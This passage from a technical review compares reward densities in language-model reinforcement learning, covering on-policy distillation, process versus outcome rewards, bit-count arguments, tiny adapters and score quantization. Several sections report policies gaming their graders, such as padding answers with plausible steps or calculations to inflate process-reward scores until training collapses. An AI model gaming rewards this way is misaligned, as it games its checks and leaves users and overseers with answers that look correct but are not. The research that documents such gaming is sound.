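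According to the article, the number of bits the teacher supplies is proportional to the rollout's length. To measure the advantage over a single verdict, Thinking Machines Lab first trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning on DeepMath, using a rank-128 adapter. The trained model then became the teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy reached the teacher's AIME score in fewer than 10 gradient steps, compared with 70 for reinforcement learning. The article estimates that distillation takes 7 to 10 times fewer steps and 50 to 100 times less computation. The reduction in computation is larger because distillation also works with shorter rollouts and smaller batches.

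Another run trained the student on a single mathematics problem for 20 steps of 256 rollouts each, and the student still came close to the teacher's AIME score. Binary verdicts on all 5,120 rollouts could have carried at most log₂ 5,121 ≈ 12.3 bits about that problem's correct result. The student evidently learned the teacher's general way of working through problems.

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes an earlier, larger-scale comparison of two ways to continue training an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from a teacher's written answers.

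| Further training | AIME 2024 | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | not given |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

Distillation improved the model more than reinforcement learning did, using a tenth of the compute. Reinforcement learning also did not raise the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts.

Both experiments have a serious confound, however. In the first, reinforcement learning had already found the policy that the student copied. Anyone starting with only an answer checker would have had to run those 70 steps before distilling, so distillation would have added to the total compute. In the second, the teacher was a stronger model whose own training took a lot of compute. The comparisons therefore reflect the difference between copying a policy and searching for one, as well as the difference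 in reward density. Thinking Machines Lab similarly describes reinforcement learning as a search for strategies, which distillation can skip because it needs only the final one. The confound makes the lab's broader conclusion, that dense rewards could improve learning efficiency by an order of magnitude, hard to draw from this evidence.

A cleaner test would give one student the teacher's reward for each token and another student only the total of those rewards for each rollout. Both students would then depend on the same teacher, and only the density of the rewards would differ.

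### When a per-token reward fails

Scoring every token doesn't guarantee that the student learns. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter student with two teachers. One was a copy of the student trained further with reinforcement learning. The other was a 7-billion-parameter model from the student's family, with slightly better scores in mathematics. Training with the first teacher closed more than 80% of the gap between student and teacher, while training with the second brought no improvement.

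The format was identical, so the number of marks cannot explain the difference. The failing teacher's rewards also carried information about correctness. A randomly chosen correct rollout had a higher average reward than a randomly chosen incorrect one 75% of the time with the failing teacher and 73% with the successful one. Li and colleagues suggest that the failing teacher's token rewards pull the weights in different directions and partly cancel out, but they have not tested this directly. Their other experiments suggest that, for training to succeed, the teacher must reason in a similar way to the student and have learned something the student has not.

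They also reversed the process, using a model trained with reinforcement learning as the student and its own earlier version as the teacher. The student lost almost exactly what reinforcement learning had added. When the 7-billion-parameter model was the teacher instead, the student fell to about the same level, even though this teacher scored slightly higher than the student. Dense rewards transmit the teacher's habits efficiently, whether or not those habits are an improvement. A later section covers the unintended transfer of traits.

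Per-token rewards get worse as rollouts get longer, even though long rollouts should benefit most from them. Li and colleagues cut off student rollouts at different points and let the teacher finish them. When they cut after 1,000 tokens, the teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's. After 16,000 tokens, the difference was 2 points, presumably because the teacher was continuing a text very different from its own. Training worked best when rollouts were limited to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens, and runs with limits of 10,000 and 15,000 became unstable late in training.

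Li and colleagues found that sending more numbers per token made little difference to accuracy. The standard method uses the teacher's probability only for the token that the student wrote. They also tried comparing the two models on the student's 4, 16 or 64 most likely tokens at each position.

Much of the capacity of per-token rewards goes unused. Ko, Abdali and colleagues found in *Relaxed On-Policy Distillation* that most tokens receive redundant rewards close to zero, while a few large negative ones can dominate the update and suppress plausible lines of reasoning too early. If a teacher only flagged one token in a hundred, a rollout of 10,000 tokens would carry at most about 808 bits instead of 10,000, which is still hundreds of times more than a pass/fail verdict. By controlling where and how strongly the teacher's rewards apply, Ko and colleagues needed up to 12 times fewer samples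 than other recent methods.

### Process rewards against outcome rewards

Trials without a teacher avoid the problem of copying a finished policy. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (July 2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model, on the grade-school math problems of GSM8K. They used GRPO with five rollouts per problem for 580 steps, and only the reward differed between runs. The outcome reward depended on whether the final answer was correct. The process reward was the share of steps whose calculations matched those in a reference solution, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference.

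| Reward | Accuracy on 1,319 test problems |
|---|---|
| Process only | 63.73% |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.10% |
| 50% process, 50% outcome | 57.40% |
| Outcome only | 53.75% |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.30% |

The process reward's advantage of about 10 points is too large to come from the choice of test problems, which would typically shift the difference by about 2 points. The table has one figure per condition, so the variation between training runs is unknown. That variation could explain why a small share of process reward did worse than none, a result that Palandye and colleagues attribute to conflicting signals.

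Despite its name, this process reward is one number per rollout, so correct steps get no more credit than faulty ones in the same rollout. The trial therefore compares a verdict with a finer score for the whole answer. For a four-step solution, the score has five possible values and carries at most 2.3 bits. The process reward also uses the intermediate results of the reference solutions, which the outcome reward does not use. The gain could come from this additional information, the finer scale, or both.

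The pure process reward did not improve the reasoning. On a sample of 45 problems, 22% of the solutions were logically sound, compared with 40% under the outcome reward. Their length differed from the reference by 6.5 steps on average, compared with 3.6. They also had a smaller share of matching steps, 64% compared with 77%, even though the process reward measured matching steps. The mixture with 10% outcome reward produced 60% sound solutions and 84% matching steps. The sample is small, but the pattern suggests that the model trained on the pure process reward learned to write many calculations so that some would match.

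*Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) varied the mixture of outcome and process rewards on logic puzzles, where the process reward measured agreement with a reference chain of reasoning. With outcome rewards alone, the model became worse than before training at abductive problems, which ask for an explanation of given observations. A process share of 20% was enough to reverse the decline. In the GSM8K trial, however, a 10% share seemed to hurt, so there is no general rule for the proportions yet. Both trials took their step marks from reference solutions, so they show the value of giving the model more information about a good solution, but are weaker evidence of what denser rewards achieve when the information stays the same.

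### Whether outcomes could be enough

A set of whole-rollout rewards may already contain the step rewards, much as a pile of receipts that show only totals can reveal the price of each item. If steps a and b together earn 1, a and c earn 1, and b and c earn 0, then a must be worth 1 and the others nothing. Jia and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem. They take n recorded rollouts of H steps, each with only its total reward, and look for the step rewards whose sums fit the recorded totals best. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, every policy π then satisfies

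|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≲ H^(3/2) · √(C · log(F/δ) / n)

Here J(π) is the policy's true average reward, Ĵ(π) is its average under the reconstructed step rewards, F is the number of candidate reward functions, and ≲ leaves out a constant. The coverage coefficient C is the largest factor by which π takes any step, in any situation, more often than the policy that produced the recordings. When many rollouts pass through the same situation with different beginnings and endings, errors in early and late steps cannot cancel out in every rollout's total, although they could in some.

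Earlier analyses required the recordings to cover whole rollouts, and the coefficient for that coverage can grow exponentially with H, whereas Jia and colleagues require the recordings to cover only individual steps. They conclude that if process rewards work better in practice, the likely cause is "algorithmic limitations rather than inherent statistical difficulties".

This doesn't contradict the bit counts, because the theorem leaves out factors that grow as a power of H. To keep the error bound constant, n has to grow in proportion to H³, which is a factor of 3,375 for 15 steps. The increase actually needed may be much smaller, but the theorem still allows marks on 15 steps to be several times as informative as a verdict.

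The theorem's main condition is also hard to meet with language models. If a situation consists of all the text so far, two rollouts share situations only until their first differing word. Once a rollout has diverged from all the others, each later situation appears in that rollout alone. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that at the token level, their coverage condition essentially reduces to the older one for whole rollouts. The theorem also concerns recorded data, while a policy in reinforcement learning keeps producing new rollouts.

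*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025), by a group that includes three of the same researchers, extends the analysis to that setting. It again shows that outcome rewards are almost as good as process rewards if a suitable coverage condition holds, but it also gives a family of two-step problems in which the difference is exponential. The reward in these problems depends on d unknown numbers. An algorithm that sees a reward for each step can get within ε of the best policy in about d²/ε² episodes, while any algorithm that sees only the total needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with d. Nobody has shown whether mathematical reasoning in a language model is closer to these problems or to the ones where outcome rewards are almost as good.

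*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis on the limits of AI systems, gives figures for the related task of training a verifier on labelled chains of reasoning. Step labels reduce the number of examples needed by a factor of 6.7 for chains of 20 steps and 21.7 for chains of 100. Both factors equal the number of steps divided by its natural logarithm, so they probably reflect the thesis's formula more than independent measurements. They are small enough to be compatible with the theorem of Jia and colleagues.

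### Less noise in each update

Step rewards can speed up learning even when they contain no additional information, because they make the updates less noisy. Jang (2026), in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, a correction to remarks in an interview, compares two ways of using them. One multiplies the gradient of every token by the sum of all rewards in the rollout. The other uses only the rewards from that token onward:

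g₁ = Σ_t (r₁ + … + r_T) · ∇ log π(y_t | x, y₁ … y_{t−1})

g₂ = Σ_t (r_t + … + r_T) · ∇ log π(y_t | x, y₁ … y_{t−1})

Weighting each token by the total reward and weighting it by only the rewards that come after it are both correct on average. A token cannot influence earlier rewards, so including them only adds noise. If the only reward arrives at the end, the two formulas are identical, so leaving out earlier rewards helps only when the grader gives intermediate rewards.

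Suppose a rollout has 1,000 tokens whose rewards vary independently and equally. Under the first rule, the number that multiplies each token's gradient has 1,000 times the variance of a single reward. Under the second rule, it has about 500 times the variance on average, and with the zero discount of on-policy distillation, it has the variance of just one reward. This lower variance may explain part of that method's speed, separately from the number of bits. The drawback is that a token isn't penalized for problems it causes later, unless the teacher's probability for the token already reflects them.

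### Why developers still score whole answers

Jang writes that labs would benefit greatly from the lower variance if they had good rewards for individual tokens. In practice, such rewards are hard to define and often wrong. Whether code passes its tests or an answer is helpful depends on the complete text.

DeepSeek tried process reward models while developing R1 and gave them up. Its report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), lists three difficulties. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, judging whether a step is correct is hard, because automatic labels may be poor and people cannot label enough steps. Third, the policy learns to exploit the reward model's weaknesses, and retraining the reward model takes more computation and complicates the system. DeepSeek found process reward models useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but not worth the extra computation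 in large-scale reinforcement learning. The report adds that this failure does not prove the approach unworkable.

These are objections to the graders available at the time, and on-policy distillation avoids some of them. It scores tokens, which need no definition, using the teacher's probabilities, which require no labelling. Thinking Machines Lab calls the reward "unhackable" because a low divergence always means that the teacher assigns a high probability to the student's behaviour, but if the teacher favours a wrong solution, the student still gets a high reward for copying it. The method also needs a suitable teacher, which developers of the most capable models may not have.

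The other response is to keep process reward models but trust them less. They can be biased, poorly calibrated and exploitable, whereas a reliable checker's verdict is hard to cheat. *VeriGate* (2026) therefore uses the verdict to control when step scores can affect a GRPO update.

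## The view that counting bits measures the wrong thing

The arguments over dense rewards all assume that a model would learn more if the grader sent it more bits. On the third view, this assumption is wrong, because reinforcement learning works much faster than the bit counts suggest. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative estimates that pretraining supplies at least 30,000 times as much information per token as reinforcement learning. Yet a few hundred or a few thousand steps of reinforcement learning can take a model from barely managing a task to almost always succeeding. Large gains sometimes appear within ten steps, whereas ten steps of pretraining achieve almost nothing.

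### Few bits about the right thing

The proposed explanation builds on the point, made in the discussion of the one-bit limit, that a verdict concerns only success at the task, while much of the information in pretraining text has little to do with it. Proponents describe this difference using the signal-to-noise ratio, the strength of the wanted part of a signal relative to the rest. In these terms, a verdict is a small, clean signal, while text is a large one in which noise obscures most of what matters for the task.

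Proponents of this view cite a familiar effect in pretraining. When developers lower the learning rate late in a run, the prediction loss falls quickly, although each token carries no more information than before. Smaller steps average the noise over more text, so the model can learn regularities that the noise had hidden. On this view, reinforcement learning gains precision in a similar way but concentrates it on one kind of task, which would also explain why the resulting abilities are so uneven.

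Proponents of this view concede that a few well-aimed bits are enough only if the model is already close to the desired behaviour. Nobody could teach a model English with verdicts. Systems that learned simple Atari games from scratch needed enormous amounts of play, whereas a person, who already knows how to see and act, learns them in minutes. Developers of language models therefore often add a stage called mid-training, in which the model learns from text that resembles the target task. This raises the pass rate, so that verdicts vary, and leaves less for the reward to change.

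The comparison of speeds between reinforcement learning and pretraining is weaker than it looks. Ten steps of reinforcement learning can include thousands of long rollouts, and they start from a trained model, whereas pretraining starts from random weights. Supervised training can also be fast from a good starting point. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which a thousand worked examples were enough to teach a model to reason. A fairer test would start reinforcement learning and supervised training from the same model.

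### Training a model on its own successes

In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the policy writes many answers, a checker discards the wrong ones, and the policy learns to imitate the rest token by token. Proponents of the third view say this method works less well in practice than reinforcement learning, even though a bit count should strongly favour it because it computes a loss on every token, while reinforcement learning uses one verdict per rollout.

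In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) tested this with Qwen3-4B-Base on puzzles that ask for a single integer, such as the sum of the numbers in a range that pass certain filters. Fine-tuning and GRPO used the same 73 training problems, all of which the model could sometimes solve. Chaudhry tried nine settings for fine-tuning and used the best one, but ran GRPO with a single recipe without tuning it.

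| Training | Accuracy on 300 new problems |
|---|---|
| None | 67.3% |
| Fine-tuning on successes, sampled once | 66.9% |
| Fine-tuning on successes, three rounds of sampling | 70.1% |
| GRPO | 77.8% |

GRPO used more rollouts here, but it also led by 8.4 and 9.2 points on two other problem sets where the rollout counts were equal. Accuracy fell to 47.7% in a single control run with random verdicts, so the content of the verdicts mattered.

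A careful bit count avoids this problem. The policy wrote the successful answers itself, so their tokens carry no new information about the grader. The only new information is which answers passed, which is again one verdict per rollout. Each puzzle has one correct integer, so the verdicts on the 192 rollouts per problem used for fine-tuning carried at most log₂ 193 ≈ 7.6 bits about it. Those on GRPO's roughly 263 rollouts per problem carried at most 8.0 bits. The two methods had almost the same amount of information available but ended 11 points apart.

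The methods are also mathematically close. Fine-tuning on fresh successes is a policy-gradient update with an advantage of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. In the running example, answers A, B and C would get 1 instead of +0.625, and the other five would get 0 instead of −0.375. Subtracting a baseline does not change the expected update, so both methods move the policy in the same direction on average, with different amounts of noise.

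The similarity ends once the policy has changed. Further training on the old answers pulls it towards their exact wording, including features that had nothing to do with success. Sampling new answers from the updated policy should reduce this problem, and Chaudhry recovered about 30% of the gap with three rounds.

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, sampled new answers at every iteration and found almost no gap between GRPO and imitation of the model's own successes. Imitation, with a correction for slightly outdated samples, raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on three mathematics tests from 23.6% to 56.1%, and GRPO raised it to 56.3%. Imitation was faster in the first 100 to 200 iterations, but the model's answers lost variety and GRPO overtook it. Whether learning from one's own successes works less well therefore depends heavily on how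 often the model produces new ones.

### Thirteen trained parameters

If reinforcement learning only makes a small adjustment, a tiny adapter should be able to store it. Thinking Machines had gone down to 3 million parameters. Morris and colleagues went much further with a method called TinyLoRA, which changes each weight matrix W to

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

The matrices U, Σ and V come from W and describe the two directions in which W acts most strongly. P₁ to P_u are fixed random matrices. Training changes only the u coefficients v₁ to v_u, and many layers can share them. Thirteen coefficients of 16 bits each take up 26 bytes.

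The experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the grade-school problems of GSM8K, either with GRPO or by supervised fine-tuning on given answers.

| Trained parameters | GRPO | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

The GRPO run used 12 rollouts for each of 7,500 problems, so its verdicts carried at most 7,500 × log₂ 13 ≈ 28,000 bits about the correct answers. The adapter's 13 coefficients can store only 208 bits, so the improvement from 76% to 91% required less than 1% of the information the verdicts could have supplied. The adapter stores under 0.03 bits per training problem, which is too little to have memorized the answers.

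Morris and colleagues explain the difference between the methods by how each separates useful features from incidental ones. Suppose a policy solves half of its problems. It checks its arithmetic in half of its rollouts, and 60% of those pass, compared with 40% of the others. Half of its rollouts begin with the word "First", which doesn't affect success. With a baseline of 0.5, each pass has an advantage of +0.5 and each failure −0.5. The table shows the total advantage of all rollouts with each feature.

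| Rollouts | Average total for checking | Typical random total for "First" |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | +5 | ±3.5 |
| 1,000 | +50 | ±11 |
| 10,000 | +500 | ±35 |

The total for checking arithmetic grows in proportion to the number of rollouts, but the total for beginning with "First" grows only with the square root of that number, because passes and fails mostly cancel out. With enough samples, the reward therefore separates the useful feature from the useless one. A worked answer with both features doesn't show which one matters, so supervised training teaches both, and a small adapter has to use some of its capacity for the useless one.

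This account fits the results, but the comparison is confounded because the supervised runs imitated answers that the model had not written. Morris and colleagues note that the outcome might differ with the model's own answers, so part of the gap could come from the unfamiliar style of the training text.

The 15-point gain also depends on how one measures the untrained model. Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) found in *How Low Can You Go* that the untrained model already solved 91.7% of GSM8K problems, not 76%. In a second experiment, on harder problems, Morris and colleagues compared the trained model with untrained scores from an earlier study of base models, which have had no instruction training. Those scores probably belong to the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, because they are within a point of what Kulkarni and colleagues measured for that version on GSM8K, MATH-500 and AMC 2023.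 The model that Morris and colleagues trained was the instruction-tuned version.

| Test | Untrained score given by Morris, probably for the base version | Instruct version with 13 trained parameters (Morris) | Untrained instruct version (Kulkarni) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.2% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| MATH-500 | 64.6% | 74.6% | 75.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 30.1% | 36.3% | 36.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 3.3% | 16.0% | 13.3% |
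| AMC 2023 | 30.0% | 54.5% | 50.0% |
| Minerva Math | 25.7% | 27.1% | 41.2% |

The untrained instruct version scores within 5 points of the trained one on five of the six tests, and 14 points higher on the sixth, Minerva Math. The set-ups differ, for example in maximum answer length, but the table suggests that the 13 parameters added little to what instruction training had already achieved. In the first experiment, they may mainly have adapted the model to the expected form of answer. Morris and colleagues similarly suggest that the model already has the knowledge and only its style needs to change, for instance towards longer answers.

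Kulkarni and colleagues found similar evidence in the base version, which solved 64.9% of GSM8K problems when it sampled its tokens at random and 88.0% when it always chose the most likely token. GRPO with 256 trained parameters raised accuracy by 15.6 points with random sampling, but by only 0.2 points with the most likely tokens. Training mostly made the random samples more like the answers the model already gave when it chose the most likely tokens.

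Very small adapters also don't work for every model. GRPO with at most four trained parameters improved Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models by no more than 1.9 points. Morris and colleagues found that Llama needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen to reach the same accuracy, and they say Qwen may have seen similar problems during pretraining.

The number of bits in an update is still useful for ruling out memorization. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, prove a limit on how far a model's accuracy on new problems of the same kind can fall below its accuracy on the training problems. With many sampled answers per problem, the limit is approximately

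√((C · ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m)

where C is the size of the update in bits, m the number of training problems and δ the accepted chance that the limit fails. For 208 bits, 7,500 problems and δ = 0.05, it is about 10 percentage points. An update of millions of bits would get no useful guarantee from the same formula.

Zhu and colleagues also found that dense, per-token rewards can speed up learning even when an adapter can't store any more information. They trained tiny adapters on mathematics, either directly with reinforcement learning or by on-policy distillation from a teacher already trained that way. Distillation reached about 10% higher training rewards in the same number of steps, though the teacher had already done the searching during its own training.

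### Three reward densities under one algorithm

Gernitis's test of rank-1 adapters, described earlier, also compares the reward densities directly. It trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on MATH with the same GRPO program and three different rewards. An answer checker gave one verdict per rollout, an existing process reward model, Math-Shepherd, scored every step, or the larger Qwen3-8B acted as a teacher and rewarded every token. The experiment ran each reward three times at each of five adapter ranks and three times with full fine-tuning, for 54 runs. Within each of these settings, only the reward differed. The table gives average accuracy on 100 held-out problems, of which the untrained model solved about 37.5%.

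| Adapter rank | One verdict, final | Step scores, peak | Per-token reward, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0% | 46.7% | 42.7% |
| 4 | 46.7% | 50.0% | 40.7% |
| 16 | 52.7% | 45.7% | 45.0% |
| 64 | 53.7% | 48.3% | 44.0% |
| 256 | 54.7% | 51.0% | 43.0% |
| Full fine-tuning | 55.3% | 48.3% | 42.0% |

The rank made no consistent difference with any reward. The sparsest reward gave the best final accuracy, about 52% on average, compared with 43% for the densest. With step scores, accuracy peaked at about 48% and then collapsed to zero. The figures for step scores come from the best point of each run, so they overstate final accuracy.

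The single verdict's lead supports the view that what the bits measure matters more than how many there are. The verdict measures correctness, as the test does, while the per-token reward measures resemblance to the teacher. But 100 training steps are too few to show which reward is better in the long run. Accuracy under distillation was still rising, and the teacher's answers averaged about 3,200 tokens, while the student had to stop at 1,536. All the runs were also tested on the same 100 problems, which alone leaves each score uncertain by about 5 points.

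The teacher may also have been a poor match for the student. In the Thinking Machines Lab experiment on distillation, the teacher was a trained copy of the student's base model. Gernitis used a larger model that gave much longer answers. The training also penalized the student for moving away from its starting model, which made the teacher harder to imitate.

The experiment refutes the simple prediction that, with a fixed number of rollouts, the reward with the most bits produces the best model. It provides little evidence about skills that the base model lacks, and the runs were too short to show whether denser rewards eventually need larger adapters.

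### How summed step scores ended in collapse

The collapse under step scores came from how the program added them up. It treated every line break as the end of a step, which cut even ordinary answers into many steps. Math-Shepherd, without seeing the correct answer, scored how plausible each step looked. The program then subtracted the group's average score from each step's score and credited each step with the sum of its own result and all later ones. A policy could therefore increase its reward by adding steps that scored above average, whether or not it finished the problem.

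Longer sums also vary more. The sum of S independent scores, each with a standard deviation of 1, has a standard deviation of √S, so 81 steps are enough to produce a spread of 9. The spread of the advantages peaked at about 9 with step scores, compared with 1.0 for distillation, which did not sum its rewards, and 0.64 for single verdicts.

The order of events was similar across runs. The spread peaked around step 28 on average, while answers were still 400 to 860 tokens long. By about step 70, almost every answer hit the length limit, and by step 79 accuracy had collapsed because the answers no longer reached a final result. By then, all the rollouts in a group ran on without finishing and earned nearly equal rewards, so the advantages shrank towards zero and training no longer corrected the policy.

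Gernitis attributes the collapse to the large advantages, arguing that they acted like a learning rate nine times too high. This probably overstates their effect. The program capped the size of each gradient, and its optimizer, AdamW, rescales updates by the recent size of the gradients, so an advantage nine times as large doesn't produce an update nine times as large. The incentive to add steps is enough to explain the growing length, though the early spike may have made it worse.

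Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (*Stop Summation*, 2025) found independent evidence that summing the scores is the problem. Training collapsed almost immediately when they summed scores from a process reward model trained on human step labels. The policy learned to write introductory thoughts, which scored well, and stopped solving the problem. They instead credited each step with the lowest score from that step onward, and gave zero credit to steps after the worst one.

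Suppose four steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.3. Summing the scores gives the first step a credit of 2.2, while the new rule, which takes the minimum, gives it 0.2. If the policy adds five empty remarks scoring 0.9 each at the start, the opening step's credit rises to 6.7 under the sum but stays at 0.2 under the minimum.

With this rule, training on step scores reached the same accuracy as training on verdicts in about 30% as many training steps. Cheng and colleagues got their best model by adding verdicts for a tenth of the problems. Some exploitation of the scores remained, including answers that shrank to a single step. The minimum discards most of the information in the step scores, yet the policy learned far more from it than from their sum.

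### When nothing is known beforehand

Bit counts predict learning much better when prior knowledge is useless. Ledden, in *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, trained small neural networks to output a target number that had been chosen at random between 1 and N. One network was given the target, as in supervised learning. Another received only a signal for whether each guess was right, and a third received a reward based on the guess's distance from the target.

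| N | Bits needed ÷ bits in a first verdict | Episodes with right or wrong | Episodes when shown the number | Episodes with distance reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 19 | 2 | 7,004 |
| 100 | 82 | 129 | 2 | more than 10,000 |
| 500 | 431 | 599 | 2 | more than 10,000 |

The second column is a rough forecast. For N = 100, identifying the number takes 6.64 bits, and a verdict on a guess with a 1% chance of success carries 0.081 bits, so the forecast is 82 episodes; the measured result was 129. The forecast is too low in every row, but for the two larger values of N it is within about 60% of the result. Assuming a full bit per verdict would have predicted 7 episodes for N = 100.

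Ledden finds that the number of episodes grows as N to the power of 0.89 and takes this as a sign that the network did slightly better than random search. But random guessing with repetition needs N attempts on average, and the network needed more than that every time. An overhead that matters most for small N would also bring the exponent below 1.

The distance reward result counts against the view that more bits are enough. The task was to find a number between 1 and 10. After one guess, the exact distance leaves at most two candidates, so an ideal learner would need no more than three guesses, but the network took 7,004 episodes. Ledden blames the partial credit for near misses, which the network could collect without being exactly right. A learner may be unable to use the information it gets, even when information is scarce. This evidence comes only from small networks, because a version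 with language models had poor settings and succeeded in only 3 of 120 runs.

### What the reward has to supply

The memorization runs and the 13-parameter adapter are opposite extremes in how much information the training signal must supply. Teaching a model 7,500 random numbers between 1 and 1,000 takes about 75,000 bits, all of which must come from that signal. Picking one useful habit out of 1,000 that the model already has takes only about 10 bits. The number of bits a reward carries therefore limits learning severely when the reward has to supply the content, but very little when it selects among existing abilities.

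The distance to a desired behaviour can be expressed as −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the untrained policy already shows it. A solution that the policy finds once in 64 attempts is 6 bits away. In Chaudhry's experiment, the untrained model solved 98% of a set of 100 test problems at least once in 64 attempts, and the models trained with GRPO solved about 96%. The accuracy of a single sampled attempt, however, rose from 42.5% to between 70% and 77%. The reward mainly made the model reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve. (Some of the early successes may have been lucky guesses, since a wrong method can still produce the right integer.)

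A behaviour can take few bits to specify and still be hard to find. If the secret string in the earlier guessing game had 20 decimal digits instead of binary ones, specifying it would take only 66 bits, but the policy would need about 10²⁰ attempts to find it by chance, and the grader would fail every attempt until then. Dense rewards are most valuable in similar cases, where a model can produce each part of a behaviour but almost never produces them all together.

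Shannon's measure also leaves out computation. The answer to a mathematics problem follows from the question, so it carries no new information for a reasoner with unlimited computing power, but a language model can learn a lot from it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a different measure, epiplexity, for the structure that a learner with limited computation can extract from data. It excludes content that looks random to such a learner, such as the output of a pseudorandom number generator. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* points out that training a reward model on human preference data can only lose information, yet reinforcement learning with that reward model gives better results than training the policy on the data directly. The data processing inequality limits what the policy can learn from the preferences, but not how much computation that learning takes.

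## How much a continuous score adds to a verdict

A continuous score carries limited information in practice, because it can take only finitely many values and part of it is noise. Without these limits, a single score could carry more information than all the verdicts in a training run, since the decimals of a real number can encode a text of any length.

### Levels and noise

Quantization rounds a number to one of a fixed set of values. A score with 2^b possible values carries at most b bits, so a score in hundredths carries at most 6.66 bits.

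Noise usually sets a lower limit. Suppose a score is the answer's true quality plus an independent error, and both follow a bell curve (a normal distribution). The information in the score about quality is the score's total uncertainty minus the uncertainty that the error alone would cause:

I = ½ log₂(σ_Q² + σ_N²) − ½ log₂ σ_N² = ½ log₂(1 + σ_Q²/σ_N²)

Here σ_Q² is the variance of the quality, σ_N² is the variance of the error, and σ_Q²/σ_N² is the signal-to-noise ratio. If the errors vary as much as the quality does, the ratio is 1 and the score carries half a bit. A ratio of 15, where the typical error is about a quarter of the typical difference in quality, gives 2 bits. Each further bit requires roughly four times the ratio. To carry 6.66 bits about quality, a score would need a ratio of about 10,200, where the typical error is about 1% of the typical difference in quality.

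When half the answers deserve to pass, a verdict that is wrong 10% of the time carries 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits about the correct verdict. That is slightly more than the half bit the noisy score carries about quality, however many decimals the score has. This comparison favors the score, because its half bit covers the whole range of quality. The score carries only 0.28 bits about whether an answer is better than average.

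### What a threshold discards

A developer can also turn a score into a verdict by passing every answer above some threshold. This can't add information about quality, by the data processing inequality. The table shows how much information it removes if quality and error are both normally distributed and the threshold is the average score.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Bits in the full score | Bits after the threshold | Share kept |
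|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.069 | 0.043 | 63% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 56% |
| 15 | 2.00 | 0.74 | 37% |
| 100 | 3.33 | 0.90 | 27% |

Thresholding a score into a verdict loses the most information when the score is precise. When the score is very noisy, its decimals are mostly error, and the verdict retains nearly two thirds of the little information the score carries.

Reducing a weak radio signal to its sign keeps 2/π, or about 64%, of the channel's capacity (Koch and Lapidoth, 2011, *Asymmetric Quantizers Are Better at Low SNR*). At that rate, about 157 binary verdicts carry as much information as 100 continuous scores. The result assumes Gaussian noise, a signal much weaker than the noise, and a threshold in the middle. *Analysis of 1-bit Output Noncoherent Fading Channels in the Low SNR Regime* (2010) derives about the same loss for general signals.

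Koch and Lapidoth prove that the loss disappears if the sender usually transmits nothing and occasionally sends a very strong pulse, and the receiver sets a high threshold. The closest equivalent in training is a problem on which a rare answer is far better than all the others. But the sender in their proof designs the signal, whereas a grader has to work with whatever answers the policy writes. *At Low SNR Asymmetric Quantizers Are Better* (2012) points out that such signals also carry few bits per use.

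A few extra grades recover most of the information lost in a binary verdict. *On the capacity of the dither-quantized Gaussian channel* (2014) cites numerical results in which four levels keep 95% of the capacity at a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, and eight levels keep 85% at a ratio of 100. These figures are optimistic for a grader because they assume well-chosen signals and levels. Still, they suggest that a hundred levels are rarely necessary.

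The loss also depends on whether quality varies continuously. *Transceiver Design with Low-Precision Analog-to-Digital Conversion* (2008) proves that a central threshold is best when the signal has only two equally likely values. At a ratio of 1, the verdict then carries 0.37 bits instead of 0.28. Right-or-wrong tasks resemble this case. If the errors also never exceed half the gap between right and wrong, a threshold at the midpoint loses nothing. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) bases its case for coarser rewards on this observation.

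### How finely judges score

Language models acting as judges use far fewer values than their scales offer. In *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026), three models scored the same 15,406 answers in several formats. On a scale from 0 to 100, each judge used only 33 to 37 of the 101 values, and between 75% and nearly 100% of its scores were multiples of five. The table converts these results into bits, using the number of equally common levels that would have the same entropy as the scores.

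| Format | Levels offered | Effective levels | Entropy in bits | Maximum in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 2 | 1.9–2.0 | 0.89–1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 to 5 | 5 | 3.8–4.4 | 1.91–2.15 | 2.32 |
| 0 to 100 | 101 | 9.1–12.4 | 3.18–3.63 | 6.66 |

Moving from five levels to 101 therefore adds at most about 1.7 bits. The number of effective levels depended almost entirely on the format and little on the choice of judge.

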